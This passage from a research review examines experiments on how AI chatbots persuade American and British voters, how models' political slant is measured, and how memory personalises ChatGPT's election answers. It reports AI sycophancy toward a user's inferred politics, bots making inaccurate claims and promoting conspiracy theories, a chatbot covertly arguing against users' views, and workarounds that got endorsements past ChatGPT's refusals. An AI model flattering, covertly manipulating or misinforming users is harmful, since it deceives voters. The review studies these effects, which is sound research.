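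People with conservative positions moved further than those with liberal positions on in-state tuition but less on the minimum wage, so a general openness to persuasion among conservatives can't explain both results. People who oppose in-state tuition might hold that particular view less firmly, but that would reflect the issue as much as the people.

The third explanation is that conservatives on Prolific are unusual. The participants who talked with a bot gave Kamala Harris a higher average rating than Donald Trump (2.96 against 2.19), so the sample probably leaned left. Conservatives who join Prolific might have weaker convictions than other conservatives, which could make conservatives in general look more persuadable than they are. But again, this should have happened on both policies.

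The choice of issues is the explanation that fits best, because the result changes with the issue, but we don't know what about the issues made the difference. One guess, based on only two policies, is that the bots had more new information to offer on tuition than on the minimum wage. In a sample conversation, a participant worries about costs and places at colleges, and the bot replies that students often need to have lived in the state for a long time and finished high school there. Someone who has thought about the minimum wage for years may be less likely to hear something new.

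### Opinions on other topics

Argyle, Busby and colleagues (2025) found a similar dependence on topic in *Testing theories of political persuasion using AI*. In May 2024 they ran one experiment with 1,862 Americans on immigration and another with 1,819 on whether teachers should bring social and political views into the classroom. GPT-4 argued against each person's opinion in either a single message or a six-turn conversation. Opinions moved by about 2.5 to 4 percentage points on average, and conversations were no more persuasive than single messages.

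Argyle and colleagues expected the two topics to differ politically. Earlier research had found liberals less flexible on immigration, while conservatives were more vocal in wanting the government to restrict what schools teach. The researchers report the results by people's initial opinion on the topic, not by party. The clearest difference was that GPT-4 moved people with liberal opinions further on schools than on immigration.

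This fits the idea that people resist persuasion most on issues they feel strongly about. But Argyle and colleagues say they can't tell whether people were more open on one topic or GPT-4 wrote better messages about it. The groups were also small. In the schools experiment, each version of the message or conversation reached only 49 to 68 people with liberal opinions, compared with 158 to 166 with conservative ones.

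People with neutral opinions allow a cleaner comparison. In the schools experiment, Argyle and colleagues randomly assigned them to hear either the liberal or the conservative side, so any difference between the two effects should come from the arguments. About 180 people heard each side, split across four kinds of message. A programming error prevented the same comparison for immigration by assigning every neutral participant to the liberal side.

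Chen and colleagues discuss an experiment by Hause Lin and co-authors that tested 12 models in three elections. The bots had larger effects on voters who opposed the candidate the bot promoted than on those who supported them. This opposition gap may partly be a ceiling effect, and it doesn't show whether voters on the left or the right were easier to persuade.

### A bot that argues for the middle

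In *Using AI Persuasion to Reduce Political Polarization* (2025), the economist Johannes Walter tested a chatbot that tried to move people on both sides toward the centre. In the experiment, 811 Americans discussed US support for Ukraine with GPT-4o. They gave their opinion on a seven-point scale from ending all support to doing whatever it takes to help Ukraine win. People who started at the midpoint, which was keeping support at its current level, couldn't take part.

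The bot used different arguments to move liberals and conservatives toward the centre. The comparison group talked with a bot instructed to make people feel confident in the opinion they already had. Participants who talked with the persuasive bot ended up 0.39 of a point closer to the centre than the comparison group. The effect was still statistically significant a month later.

Walter reports that the bot was equally effective for liberals and conservatives, but the published test doesn't establish this. The test combines results from the persuasive bot and the comparison bot, and shows no significant difference in how far liberals and conservatives moved (p = 0.60). Suppose conservatives moved 0.78 of a point closer to the centre with the persuasive bot and not at all with the comparison bot, while liberals moved 0.39 of a point with either. Both groups would have moved 0.39 of a point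 on average, even though the persuasive bot was more effective than the comparison bot only among conservatives.

An interaction test would also have been imprecise. If the two groups were about equal in size, the difference between the bot's effects on them would have a standard error of about 0.14. The bot could then have moved one side twice as far as the other (0.52 points versus 0.26) without the difference being statistically significant.

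Another result hints at a difference between the two sides. People who strongly favoured helping Ukraine were more likely to moderate their views than people at the other end of the scale. They may have been more open, or the arguments for limiting support may have been better. Each side heard only arguments against its own position, which was also a limitation of Chen and colleagues' November experiment.

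Walter's second experiment, on immigration, compared GPT-4o with human persuaders and with a written list of arguments. It found no significant difference between the three in how far people's views ended up from the centre. The experiment mainly compared these formats rather than liberals and conservatives.

### The large British experiments

The largest chatbot experiments had enough participants to measure political differences precisely, but their main results include no figures by party.

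In the 2025 experiments, Hackenburg and colleagues had 19 models talk with 76,977 British adults about 707 political issues. The researchers chose the positions to balance left and right, and the bots argued for them both to people who already agreed and to people who disagreed. The data should therefore contain all four effects, although "liberal" and "conservative" mean somewhat different things in Britain.

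Conversations with the bot moved opinion by 9.4 percentage points on average, and by 15.2 points among people who initially disagreed with it. If about half of the participants disagreed at the start, the rest must have moved by about 3.6 points, almost 12 points less. Ceiling effects could account for some of that difference.

A gap this large could easily be mistaken for a difference between political groups. Suppose conservatives and liberals respond identically, but a researcher tests mostly left-slanted positions. More conservatives than liberals will disagree with the bot, so conservatives will move further on average, and the researcher might wrongly conclude that they are easier to persuade.

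In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) compared bots with human persuaders in Britain, including champion debaters and professional canvassers. The experiments on political opinions covered ten policy positions. Bots beat the debaters by 4.6 percentage points, even though the debaters had chosen the positions they expected to argue best and researched them in advance.

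Hackenburg and colleagues then checked whether this advantage varied with 14 characteristics of the people being persuaded, including political ones. The characteristics defined 49 overlapping groups, and the bots had a significant advantage in 45 of them. The researchers also ran interaction tests and, after correcting for the number of tests, found that the advantage varied with only two of the characteristics. It was 8.7 points among people who began fairly opposed to the position and 3.7 among those who began fairly favourable, and it was somewhat larger among people who knew less about the issue.

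That is the right kind of test, but it measures whether the bots' advantage over human persuaders differs between left and right, not whether the bots' own effect does. If bots moved conservatives 10 points and liberals 15, while humans moved them 4 and 9, the bots' advantage would be 6 points in both groups. The test would find no political difference, even though both bots and humans moved liberals 5 points more than conservatives.

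In these experiments, bots made about 37 checkable factual claims per conversation. When the researchers limited them to the length and speed of human messages, the bots made about 12 and were no more persuasive than debaters who had practised against them. Across the kinds of persuader, those who made more claims were more persuasive. A bot that can find more claims for one side could therefore be more persuasive on that side, even if readers of both parties respond equally. It might also matter if the claims for one side were less accurate.

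Among people the researchers contacted again five to ten months later, the bots' average effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. If the difference in effect between liberals and conservatives shrank proportionally, a 3-point gap right after the conversation would be less than half a point by then, too small for most experiments to detect.

### Comparing the experiments

The table lists what each experiment can show about a difference between political groups. "Both gaps combined" means the direction gap plus the reader gap.

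| Study | Gap measured | Result | Main confound or limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fisher and colleagues | Direction, reader and opposition gaps | No clear difference between the parties | The "neutral" bot moved people left on liberal topics, and the groups were small |
| Chen and colleagues, November experiment | Both gaps combined | Larger effects toward the Democratic position on tuition, but the reverse on the minimum wage on the full scale | Differences between texts and readers are mixed, and there were only two policies |
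| Argyle and colleagues | Both gaps combined, by opinion on the topic | People with liberal opinions moved further on schools than on immigration | Differences between texts and readers are mixed |
| Lin and co-authors | Opposition gap | Larger effects on voters who opposed the candidate | Supporters had less room to move |
| Walter | Both gaps combined | Reported as equal for liberals and conservatives | No interaction test, and each side heard different arguments |
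| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2025 | Opposition gap | 15.2 points among people who disagreed, 9.4 overall | Possible ceiling effects, and no party figures in the main results |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, 2026 | Differences in the bots' advantage over humans | Larger advantage among people who began opposed | Says nothing about whether bots affect one party more, and no party figures in the main results |

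## Differences in the text and in trust of the machine

A chatbot could persuade liberals and conservatives by different amounts even if both groups reason in the same way. The model might write better arguments for one side, or people in one party might trust it less. If both are true of current chatbots, they have opposite effects on the gap between the two groups in the most common kind of experiment.

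Suppose a model writes slightly weaker arguments for conservative positions, so its left-slanted messages move a trusting reader 10 points and its right-slanted ones only 8. The direction gap is 2, and there is no reader gap. Now suppose Republicans trust the model less, which cuts every effect on them by a tenth. Left-slanted messages then move them 9 points and right-slanted ones 7.2. The direction gap hardly changes (1.9), but the reader gap is now −0.9.

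An experiment in which the bot only argues against people's views would compare the 9 points that Republicans moved left with the 8 points that Democrats moved right. This 1-point difference is about half the direction gap, because Republicans' distrust of the machine reduces how far they move left and so offsets part of the weakness of the conservative messages. If distrust cut the effects on Republicans by a fifth, the difference would disappear.

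### How researchers measure a model's slant

The easiest way to measure a model's political leaning is to give it a political questionnaire. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* (2025) used 46 questions from a 2022 survey of 60,000 American voters and asked each model to answer as if it were a voter. On the resulting scale, strong Democrats averaged −3 and strong Republicans about +4.2. Every model scored on the Democratic side, and xAI's Grok models were the most conservative on average.

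Models' answers to political questionnaires depend on who seems to be asking. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) tested six models and found that all of them leaned left on three instruments. Their answers were closer to those of Democrats on 57–63% of 1,540 survey questions, and on 75–82% of the 293 questions that divided the parties most. But the answers shifted a great deal when the prompt indicated that a conservative Republican was asking. The paper attributes this to sycophancy, a model's tendency to match the user's apparent views. A conservative who mentions his politics may therefore get text that leans less to the left than what a researcher or a liberal user gets.

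Another way to measure slant is to ask people to rate it. *Popular AI Models Show Partisan Bias When Asked to Talk Politics* (Harrison, 2025) describes a study by Sean Westwood, Justin Grimmer and Andrew Hall, who put 30 political questions to 24 models from eight companies. More than 10,000 Americans rated the answers. They saw nearly all the models' answers as left-leaning on 18 of the questions. Republicans saw a stronger slant than Democrats did, but even Democrats saw a slant in models from seven of the eight companies.

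These ratings measure readers' impressions of a text. Those impressions matter for trust, but a factually correct answer can still seem slanted. One model's answer on the death penalty argued for abolition without mentioning victims' families or deterrence, and people rated it as left-leaning. When the researchers told models to be neutral, people found the answers less biased and were more inclined to trust them.

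A Washington Post investigation, reprinted in Jewish World Review's *AI politically biased*, checked whether models answered political questions with arguments from the left, the right or both. According to The Decoder's *Most major AI chatbots still lean left on political questions*, even Arya, which the right-wing platform Gab advertises as conservative, gave a left-leaning argument twelve times as often as a right-leaning one.

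Researchers in Sweden collected about 148,000 texts by six models on 107 political issues and compared them with the parties' positions in the 2026 election. Chalmers University of Technology's *Five out of six AI chatbots stay in the political middle-ground* (2026) reports that most of the models were near the middle of Swedish politics. A model that looks left-leaning to Americans may look moderate in a country with different parties.

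In October 2026, Convovo, a research studio that works on conversational AI, asked GPT-6.1 Sol and Grok 4.7 whom to vote for in 479 American elections, three times each, and told them to name one candidate. The Taiwanese journalist 林 (2026) reports in *AI也有政黨傾向？* that GPT refused 313 times and Grok 375 times, and that otherwise GPT nearly always chose the Democrat and Grok the Republican.

The set-up affected the results here too. When Convovo switched off web search and listed the candidates with their parties, Grok refused all three times in 441 of the elections. OpenAI objected that people using ChatGPT would not get such recommendations because the consumer apps declined to answer. But Сизов (2026), in *Грок обирає республіканців, а OpenAI обирає демократів*, reports that Tapan Parikh, who led the study, got largely similar recommendations from the apps with simple workarounds.

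The table compares results for OpenAI and xAI, including a test by Anthropic, the company that makes Claude.

| Test | OpenAI | xAI's Grok |
|---|---|---|
| Ratings by American users, 2025 | Most left-leaning of eight companies | Second most left-leaning |
| Washington Post questions | GPT-5.5 gave only left-leaning arguments in 80% of answers | Only left-leaning arguments more often than only right-leaning ones |
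| Swedish writing tasks, 2026 | Mostly neutral | Stood apart on migration, crime and gender |
| Forced choice of candidate, 2026 | GPT-6.1 Sol chose Democrats 97% of the time | Grok 4.7 chose Republicans 92% of the time |
| Anthropic's even-handedness test, 2025 | GPT-5 scored 89% | Grok 4 scored 96% |

Different tests rate Grok as left-leaning, right-leaning or almost perfectly even-handed. Some of this variation is due to changes between versions, but the tests also measure different things. Most measure latent slant, whereas most of the persuasion experiments used prompted slant. A model that gives only liberal arguments when no side is specified might still write an excellent conservative one on request.

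### Whether models argue better for one side

Anthropic's test, described in *Measuring political bias in Claude* (2025), comes closer to measuring how well models argue. It gives a model 1,350 pairs of requests that differ only in their politics, such as a persuasive essay for each party's health care policy. Another model judges whether the two answers are comparable in depth, engagement and strength of evidence. A model that wrote three detailed paragraphs for one side and a few bullet points for the other would score badly.

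Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 97% for even-handedness, Claude Opus 4.1 scored 95%, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% and Meta's Llama 4 scored 66%. In Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for two later Claude models, Mythos 5.1 scored 98.3%, up from 94.9% for Mythos 5. The improvement came on requests for funny stories that argue a political position and requests to convince the user of one. Mythos 5 therefore seems to have been less even-handed than Mythos 5.1 on the kind of task used in persuasion experiments, although the overall difference was small.

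These scores can't show whether conservative arguments are weaker, because an uneven pair lowers the score whichever side got the worse answer. The scores also depend on the grader. Claude and GPT-5 agreed on 92% of pairs when grading even-handedness. *Anthropic's Appendix to Measuring political bias in Claude* describes some cases of disagreement in which both sides got a helpful answer but one was clearer or more persuasive, and Claude marked the pair as uneven. For persuasion, this difference matters most, and a more lenient grader could miss it.

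Models' errors in labelling political text are another reason not to rely on AI graders alone. Sakhawat, Islam and colleagues (2026), in *Political Alignment in Large Language Models*, found that models often labelled neutral news articles as left-leaning. The models correctly identified 19.2% of far-left content but only 2.0% of far-right content. A grader that makes such errors could easily favour one side, although judging whether two essays are equally good is a different task from labelling an article.

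OpenAI introduced its own test of political bias in *Defining and evaluating political bias in LLMs* (2025). Axios' *OpenAI says GPT-5 is its least biased model yet* (2025) reports that GPT-5 showed 30% less bias than earlier models. The model stayed close to objective on neutral or slightly slanted prompts but showed moderate bias on emotionally charged ones. Its bias often took the form of personal opinions or uneven coverage of the two sides. This might matter in long political conversations, where a frustrated user can easily start using charged language.

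Comparing the three models Chen and colleagues tested doesn't support the idea that the chatbots won more supporters for the Democratic position because their arguments were uneven. If that were the reason, the least even-handed model should have had the largest Democratic advantage. GPT-5 scored lowest of the three on Anthropic's test of even-handedness, but its Democratic advantage was 9 percentage points, about the same as Grok 4's and smaller than Claude Sonnet 4.5's 14. The comparison is weak evidence, though, because it includes only three models and the estimates are imprecise.

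A more direct approach would be to have people rate the strength of the arguments without knowing what instructions the model had received. Raters would still recognize a conservative argument, so their own politics would affect the scores. Suppose Democrats rate a model's liberal arguments at 70 and its conservative ones at 50, while Republicans rate them at 55 and 65. If both parties count equally, the liberal arguments come out 5 points stronger. With twice as many Democrats as Republicans on the panel, the same ratings would produce a 10-point difference.

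Models may write more persuasive arguments for liberal positions than for conservative ones. They learn to argue from human writing, and liberals' arguments came across as more persuasive among human writers, as the section on human-written messages noted. But models could also have learned mainly from the best arguments on each side, in which case we could infer little about them from the average human writer.

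### Accuracy

There is better evidence that models are less accurate when they argue for the right. In *AI chatbots can persuade voters*, Vargiu and Nai (2025) discuss the election experiments by Hause Lin and co-authors. More than 2,300 Americans exchanged three rounds of messages with a bot that supported either Kamala Harris or Donald Trump. Lin's team ran similar experiments around the 2025 elections in Canada and Poland, and told the bots to stick to the facts.

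The researchers then checked thousands of the bots' statements. Most were accurate, but bots that supported right-leaning candidates made substantially more inaccurate claims, across countries and models. Vargiu and Nai suggest that persuasion by AI can exploit imbalances in what the models "know". Alternatively, the models may repeat claims from their training text, where supporters of those candidates may have made more inaccurate ones. The bots argued for particular politicians, so the result might not hold for arguments about policies such as zoning or the minimum wage.

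Inaccurate claims can still be persuasive, so the inaccuracies in the pro-Trump messages did not necessarily make them less effective. Of the 27 rhetorical strategies that Lin's team examined, supplying factual information was among the strongest predictors of persuasion. For a reader who doesn't check a claim, it only has to sound factual to have this effect.

Vargiu and Nai also discuss the large British experiments by Hackenburg and colleagues, in which the models that gave the most information were the most convincing and also the most error-prone. A bot that makes many claims will usually make more true ones as well, so this doesn't prove that false claims persuade. A 2026 study by Thomas Costello and co-authors, cited by DiGiuseppe and Robison, offers stronger evidence that they do. It found that language models can effectively convince people to believe conspiracy theories. A bot whose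 side has less evidence might even benefit from being free to invent some.

Errors could still matter if some readers notice them. Harris supporters are probably more likely than Trump supporters to spot a false claim in Trump's favour. If liberals discounted the right-slanted messages for that reason, conservatives would look easier to persuade in general, even though only the accuracy of the text differed.

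A weakness that only opponents notice would fit Shu and colleagues' history experiment better than generally poor writing does, because the conservative summaries moved conservatives about as far as the liberal ones did. But those summaries were factually accurate, so liberals would have had to notice something other than factual errors, such as what the summaries left out.

### Warnings that ChatGPT is biased

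American politicians and activists have given both parties reasons to distrust chatbots. Trump has repeatedly called AI "woke", and in 2025 he signed an order against "woke AI" in the federal government. Prominent Democrats have warned that AI can reproduce human biases, and some activists on the left have urged people to quit ChatGPT.

DiGiuseppe and Robison's experiment, introduced in the first section, tested how such accusations affect persuasion. It ran from December 2025 to January 2026 and covered six economic misconceptions, including the beliefs that tax cuts pay for themselves and that rent control improves the supply of affordable housing. The researchers chose topics that didn't all favour one party. Each participant had a three-round conversation with GPT-4.1, which tried to convince them of the view most economists hold. The researchers told the model to be persuasive but not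 to make up evidence.

Before the conversation, a quarter of the participants saw no warning. Another quarter read that AI systems can be biased, with no direction specified. The third group read that ChatGPT's training data leaned toward the opposing party. Republicans read about material from mainstream media, universities and progressive websites, while Democrats read about cable news, X and conservative websites. The fourth group got a similar warning and facts about OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman. Republicans learned that he had donated to Biden and saw a photo of him with Nancy Pelosi, while Democrats learned that he had donated to Trump's inauguration and saw a photo of him with Trump.

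| Warning | Average fall in agreement with the misconception (0–4 scale) | Reduction in persuasion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.20 | |
| Biased against your party | 0.93 | 23% |
| Biased against your party, plus Altman's politics | 0.86 | 28% |

The 95% confidence intervals for the two reductions overlap (9% to 35% and 16% to 40%), so the facts about Altman may have added nothing. The general warning about bias made almost no difference. People seem to have discounted the bot because they thought it was on the other political side rather than because they learned it could be wrong.

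The strongest warning also made complete changes of mind less common. Without a warning, 34.4% of participants ended up rejecting the misconception or no longer agreeing with it, compared with 22.1% of those who saw the strongest warning. But the bot still persuaded people who had just read that it was biased against them and had seen its maker beside a politician from the other party. Their views moved most of the distance that other participants' views did.

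### Whether distrust affects Republicans more

Even without a warning, Republicans were more suspicious than Democrats. DiGiuseppe and Robison asked participants about bias after the conversation, so their responses may partly reflect what the bot had just said. But Republicans also saw more slant in the AI answers that Westwood, Grimmer and Hall collected, and that study covered many more models and topics.

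The warnings raised suspicion in both parties, after which the difference between the parties was no longer statistically significant. If Republicans had already been discounting the bot, a warning should have affected them less, because they would already have partly believed it. The estimated effect was smaller among Republicans, but not significantly so (p = 0.40).

This test could have detected only a large difference between the parties. Agreement with the misconception was 0.22 standard deviations higher with the strongest warning than with no warning, with a standard error of 0.056. If the sample had about as many Democrats as Republicans, the difference between the warning's effects on the two groups would have a standard error of about 0.11. Even if the warning had three times as much effect on Democrats as on Republicans (0.33 against 0.11), the difference would have been only just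 significant.

The experiment shows that suspicion reduces persuasion, but not how much less Republicans are persuaded in ordinary circumstances. A rough estimate requires two invented figures. Suppose the strongest warning raised the share of people who suspected bias by 50 percentage points, and all of its effect came through that suspicion. Becoming suspicious would then cut persuasion by 56%. Suppose also that, without a warning, the share who were suspicious was 20 points higher among Republicans than among Democrats. Republicans would then move about 11% less, so a message that moved Democrats 10 points would move Republicans about 9. Unless the parties differ enormously in how suspicious they are, distrust is unlikely to produce a large gap between their responses.

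Distrust might also depend on what the bot argues. Someone who thinks ChatGPT is liberal has reason to discount its liberal arguments, but might find a conservative argument from it unusually convincing. People often react this way when someone seems to argue against their own side. Republicans would then resist only the left-slanted messages, which would lower the direction gap as well as the reader gap and could hide a weakness in a model's conservative writing.

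General questions about trust in AI may not measure this suspicion very well. The strongest warning lowered participants' trust in chatbots to give reliable information by only 0.10 standard deviations, half as much as it lowered their willingness to use ChatGPT again to challenge their opinions. The warning's effect did not detectably depend on how much participants had trusted chatbots beforehand. A Republican might trust ChatGPT with a recipe or a tax form but distrust what it says about immigration, so a survey could find that Republicans and Democrats trust AI equally even if they respond differently to its political arguments.

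### What suspicious people wrote

DiGiuseppe and Robison used the transcripts to study how participants responded to the warnings. They expected that people might lose interest and write less, dismiss what the bot said, or argue back. They counted words and had another model, GPT-5 mini, compare pairs of transcripts and decide which person was more argumentative or more dismissive. Each transcript went through about 30 comparisons on each quality, and a statistical model turned the results into scores, much as chess ratings are calculated from wins and losses.

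People who saw the strongest warning wrote and argued more, and showed little sign of dismissing the bot or losing interest. DiGiuseppe and Robison think motivated reasoning best explains this, since people appear to have defended their views against a source from the other side. But someone with no stake in the conclusion might also question a source more closely after hearing that it was biased, and the transcripts alone aren't enough to tell which explanation is right.

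In a conversation, the effect of trust in the machine is hard to separate from the effect of the text, because a suspicious person who raises more objections gets different arguments in reply.

Comparing people who talk with ChatGPT and people who talk with Grok can't isolate the effect of trust, because the two models also write different things. Researchers could instead show everyone the same argument and randomly credit it to ChatGPT, Grok or a human writer. Any difference in persuasion between the labels would then come from trust.

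### How the explanations fit the experiments

If models generally write weaker conservative text, left-slanted text should be more persuasive on most topics. That fits Chen and colleagues' results on in-state tuition, but not their full-scale results on the minimum wage. Models might write weaker conservative text on some issues and stronger text on others, but then the cause would be the information they have about each issue rather than a general political lean.

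Republicans' distrust of AI should make AI-written text change their views less, whatever its slant. In Fisher and colleagues' small experiment, Republicans' views changed slightly less than Democrats' on both topics, but the difference was not statistically significant. Republicans' views also changed less in Bai and colleagues' experiments, but the difference was similar for human-written messages, so distrust of AI is unlikely to be the reason.

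Distrust makes it harder to explain why chatbots moved people further toward the Democratic position on some issues, such as tuition. If Republicans were discounting what the bots said, then the arguments for that position must have been better, or Republicans more open on that issue, than the results suggest.

Both explanations also depend on which model people use. Most experiments so far used models that Americans tend to see as left-leaning, when they have an opinion. Grok 4.7 favors Republican candidates, which could give Democrats the same reason to distrust it that many Republicans have to distrust ChatGPT. An experiment with Grok might then find Democrats harder to persuade, without any change in how either party reasons.

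## Chatbots in ordinary use

In ordinary life, people choose whether to talk to a chatbot about politics, and its answers may depend on what they have told it before. The effect of AI text on a group's views therefore depends on what its members see as well as how they respond, as it does with television and social media.

### Who asks chatbots about politics

Few Americans use chatbots for election information. In a Pew Research Center survey of 5,273 adults in October 2026, 8% were using them for information about the midterms (Van Green, *Few Americans Say They Are Asking AI Chatbots for 2026 Election Information*, 2026). Most of them wanted to know candidates' positions or check something they had heard. According to *Pew finds 8% of U.S. adults use AI chatbots for election information* (2026), 40% of these users, or about 3% of all adults, wanted suggestions on how to choose whom to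 vote for. Adults under 50 were more likely to use chatbots for election information (11%) than older adults (4%).

*The Share of Americans Who Get News From AI Chatbots* (Haner, 2026) reports that 15% of people get news in general from chatbots at least sometimes, up from 9% in 2025, while 65% never do. People also read AI-written text on search pages. *Americans Increasingly Say They See AI Summaries in Search Results* (Eddy, 2026) reports that 77% of adults see these summaries at least sometimes. Search pages may therefore expose more people to AI-written political text than chatbots do, although most of the persuasion experiments use chatbots.

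Few figures on chatbot use are broken down by party. The closest come from a March 2026 poll of 1,000 adults in Verasight's *Views on AI in elections*, in which 59% of Republicans, 63% of Democrats and 67% of independents said they were not comfortable using a chatbot to help decide which candidate to vote for. If the poll included about 350 people from each party, the 4-point difference between Republicans and Democrats has a standard error of about 3.7 points, so it could easily be due to chance. The poll also measured comfort, not use. Still, it provides no evidence that Republicans' suspicion of ChatGPT makes them less willing than Democrats to take a chatbot's advice.

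Age and race may influence who asks chatbots about politics more than party does. In May 2026, 15% of registered voters planned to get political information from chatbots, according to CaucusAI's *Who's Asking AI About the 2026 Election?* (2026), and young voters and voters of colour were the most likely to. Both groups have usually leaned Democratic, so people who ask chatbots about politics might lean left overall, even if Democrats and Republicans of the same age and race use chatbots equally often.

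### The same question from different accounts

Most audits of political slant send questions to a model through an API, with no record of who is asking. ChatGPT users have accounts, and its memory feature draws on their earlier conversations. *What does ChatGPT say about the election?* (2026), from the Algorithms+Elections Project, a Princeton research group, tested whether accounts and memory change the political information people get.

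The researchers recruited 160 ChatGPT users in Texas, Ohio, Michigan, Iowa and Maine, all states with competitive Senate races, in the last days before the midterms. Participants described their politics to the researchers, who didn't share this with ChatGPT. The participants then installed a browser extension that sent questions to ChatGPT from their own accounts. The questions covered the Senate candidates, the Trump administration, local election news and whom to vote for.

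The extension sent each question to ChatGPT four times, twice with memory on and twice with it off. It repeated each setting because ChatGPT rarely gives the same answer twice, so two answers would usually differ even if memory had no effect. Two AI models, one from Anthropic and one from OpenAI, rated the slant of every answer from −3 (favours Democrats) to +3 (favours Republicans) without being told which answers used memory.

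Answers with and without memory differed in slant by 0.12 standard deviations more than two answers given under the same setting, or roughly 0.1 points on the judges' scale of −3 to +3. With memory on, answers also moved an average of 0.10 standard deviations, or about 0.08 points, toward the user's own party.

Some individual answers changed much more. For an Ohio Republican whose main concern was drug prices, the judges rated ChatGPT's voting advice −1.5 without memory and 0 with it. A Michigan Democrat whose main concern was protecting democracy got neutral advice without memory, but the version that drew on memory scored −3 and recommended the Democratic candidate.

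The judges found only two such recommendations in 576 answers to requests for voting advice, both with memory on. The slant seemed to come from what the answers emphasized, because memory made no substantial difference to their tone or to the sources they cited. By contrast, *AI chatbots are becoming political advisers* (McQue, 2026) describes chatbots recommending candidates, and Convovo's test, described in the previous section, got hundreds of recommendations by telling the models to name someone. The wording of the request probably explains much of the difference, since ChatGPT seldom seems to endorse anyone when people ask for advice in an ordinary way but may do so when they insist on a name.

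The Princeton analysis is preliminary, and the researchers expect some numbers to change. The evidence that memory alters slant (p < 0.001) is stronger than the evidence that it moves answers toward the user's own party (p < 0.05). AI judges might mistake a personal detail in an answer, such as the user's union job, for slant. But ChatGPT often has access to a user's name and rough location even with memory off, so the comparison may miss some personalization.

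A team at MIT has also found that chatbots' answers vary from user to user, but its members told the *New York Times* that it was too early to draw firm conclusions about systematic bias (Hsu, *Voters Are Asking A.I. About Elections*).

### Which parts of the table people meet

If chatbots mostly agree with their users, then in ordinary use liberals mostly read left-slanted text and conservatives mostly read right-slanted text. Chen and colleagues' November experiment measured only the effects of right-slanted text on liberals and left-slanted text on conservatives.

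The mix of left- and right-slanted text people read can determine whether liberals and conservatives converge or drift apart. In the invented table in the first section, left-slanted text moved liberals 2 points to the left and conservatives 6, while right-slanted text moved liberals 4 points to the right and conservatives 2. If these effects add up and both groups read equal amounts of each slant, liberals move an average of 1 point to the right per text and conservatives 2 points to the left, so the groups converge. If instead 80% of what each group reads agrees with its views, liberals move an average of 0.8 points to the left per text and conservatives 0.4 to the right, so the groups drift apart.

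The Princeton audit doesn't show that people are anywhere near 80%. Suppose ChatGPT's answers without memory average −0.5 on the judges' scale. A shift of 0.08 points toward each user's party would give Democrats an average of −0.58 and Republicans −0.42. Both would be reading left-slanted text, and Republicans would mostly be reading text they disagreed with. If the average without memory were zero, the same shift would give each party answers slanted slightly toward its own side.

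Users can get more agreement from chatbots by asking leading questions, stating their views or choosing a chatbot with a reputation for sharing them. The sycophancy audit in the previous section found that stating a view can change the answers a great deal. The Princeton researchers sent everyone the same neutrally worded questions, so they measured only the agreement that memory adds. People who ask about politics in their own words probably get more agreement than that, but measuring how much more would take a large sample of real conversations.

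A chatbot's political slant may also have little effect in conversation when nobody has asked for it. *The Political Ideology of Large Language Models* found in experiments that talking with a model that had not been told to take a side had no detectable effect on people's opinions. The estimate was precise enough to rule out the smallest effect the researchers had decided in advance would matter. The model was clearly persuasive when told to argue a side. In Shu and colleagues' experiment, GPT-4o's default history summaries did shift readers' opinions slightly, but the summaries covered events that few people had opinions about.

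### The sources behind the answers

Chatbots with web search base many of their answers on pages they find, which gives campaigns a way to influence what voters read. Jordan Haines, chief technology officer of Run for Something, a liberal-leaning group that encourages people to run for office, told Marketplace that candidates have an immense amount of control over what chatbots say about them (*Candidates campaign for AI attention*, 2026). His team builds software for candidates, so he has an interest in saying this, but the general idea is plausible because a candidate for a minor office may have written most of what is online about her.

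*New Analysis Finds AI Platforms Providing Voters With Inaccurate, Outdated Election Information* (Gardner, 2026) describes a study of 151,872 answers that ChatGPT, Claude, Copilot, Gemini, Perplexity and two of Google's AI search features gave about 63 election races. The answers contained 1,571,181 citations, about ten each. Accuracy varied substantially between platforms, and there were large gaps between answers to English and Spanish questions.

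A count of partisan sources would still be a poor measure of slant. A chatbot that cites a candidate's own website for her position on taxes is using a partisan source, but may be giving the user the information they wanted. It matters more whether the chatbot repeats one side's claims as facts, or can find good material for only one candidate. If one party became better at supplying such material, answers would shift in its favour for everybody. Liberals and conservatives could then both read more text from that side, even if they respond to it in the same way and the model itself has no political lean.

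### Eight weeks of covert argument

The best evidence on how much a slanted chatbot changes opinion in everyday use is a field experiment by Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, which randomly assigned 3,160 people to three groups. The first group used a chatbot that covertly argued against their existing view on an economic policy whenever the topic came up naturally. The second used an ordinary chatbot. The third used an ordinary chatbot and then had one openly persuasive conversation.

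The single open conversation moved attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations, about ten times as much as eight weeks of covert argument (0.034). On a yes-or-no question about the policy, the open conversation had an effect of 21 percentage points and the covert argument had an effect of 1. Velez and colleagues conclude that survey experiments probably overstate the danger chatbots pose to democracies, because a chatbot can't force its users into a political debate.

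That conclusion is reasonable for a chatbot that discusses its topic only when a user brings it up. It is less certain for one that raises the topic itself or leans the same way on every political question for years. Some people also ask for political advice, including the 3% of adults who wanted help choosing a candidate, and they might be more open to an argument than people who ask about a household budget.

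The experiment's abstract doesn't report effects by party. Any difference between the parties would mix the direction gap with the reader gap, as in Chen and colleagues' November experiment. It could also reflect how often each party's members discussed the policy. If Democrats brought it up with their chatbot twice as often as Republicans did, they would hear twice as many arguments and might move twice as far, even if each argument had the same effect on both.

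The experiment was also too small to detect a realistic difference between the parties. If the three groups were equally large, with as many Democrats as Republicans, the estimated difference between the parties in the effect of the covert chatbot compared with the ordinary one would have a standard error of about 0.09 standard deviations. Adjusting for people's earlier answers might reduce that by a third, but the effects on the two parties would still have to differ by about 0.11 standard deviations, more than three times the average effect, for the result to be significant.

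### Whether AI persuasion has any effect outside experiments

Tadepalli (2026) argues in *Where is all the AI persuasion?* that if AI were as persuasive in real life as it is in experiments, there should be signs of it by now. He looks first at the 2026 midterms, in which campaigns spent at least $187 million on AI-generated advertisements. Republicans accounted for about 90% of that spending. If the advertisements had worked, he argues, Republicans should have done better than the polls predicted, but the polls underestimated Democrats by about four points in key races.

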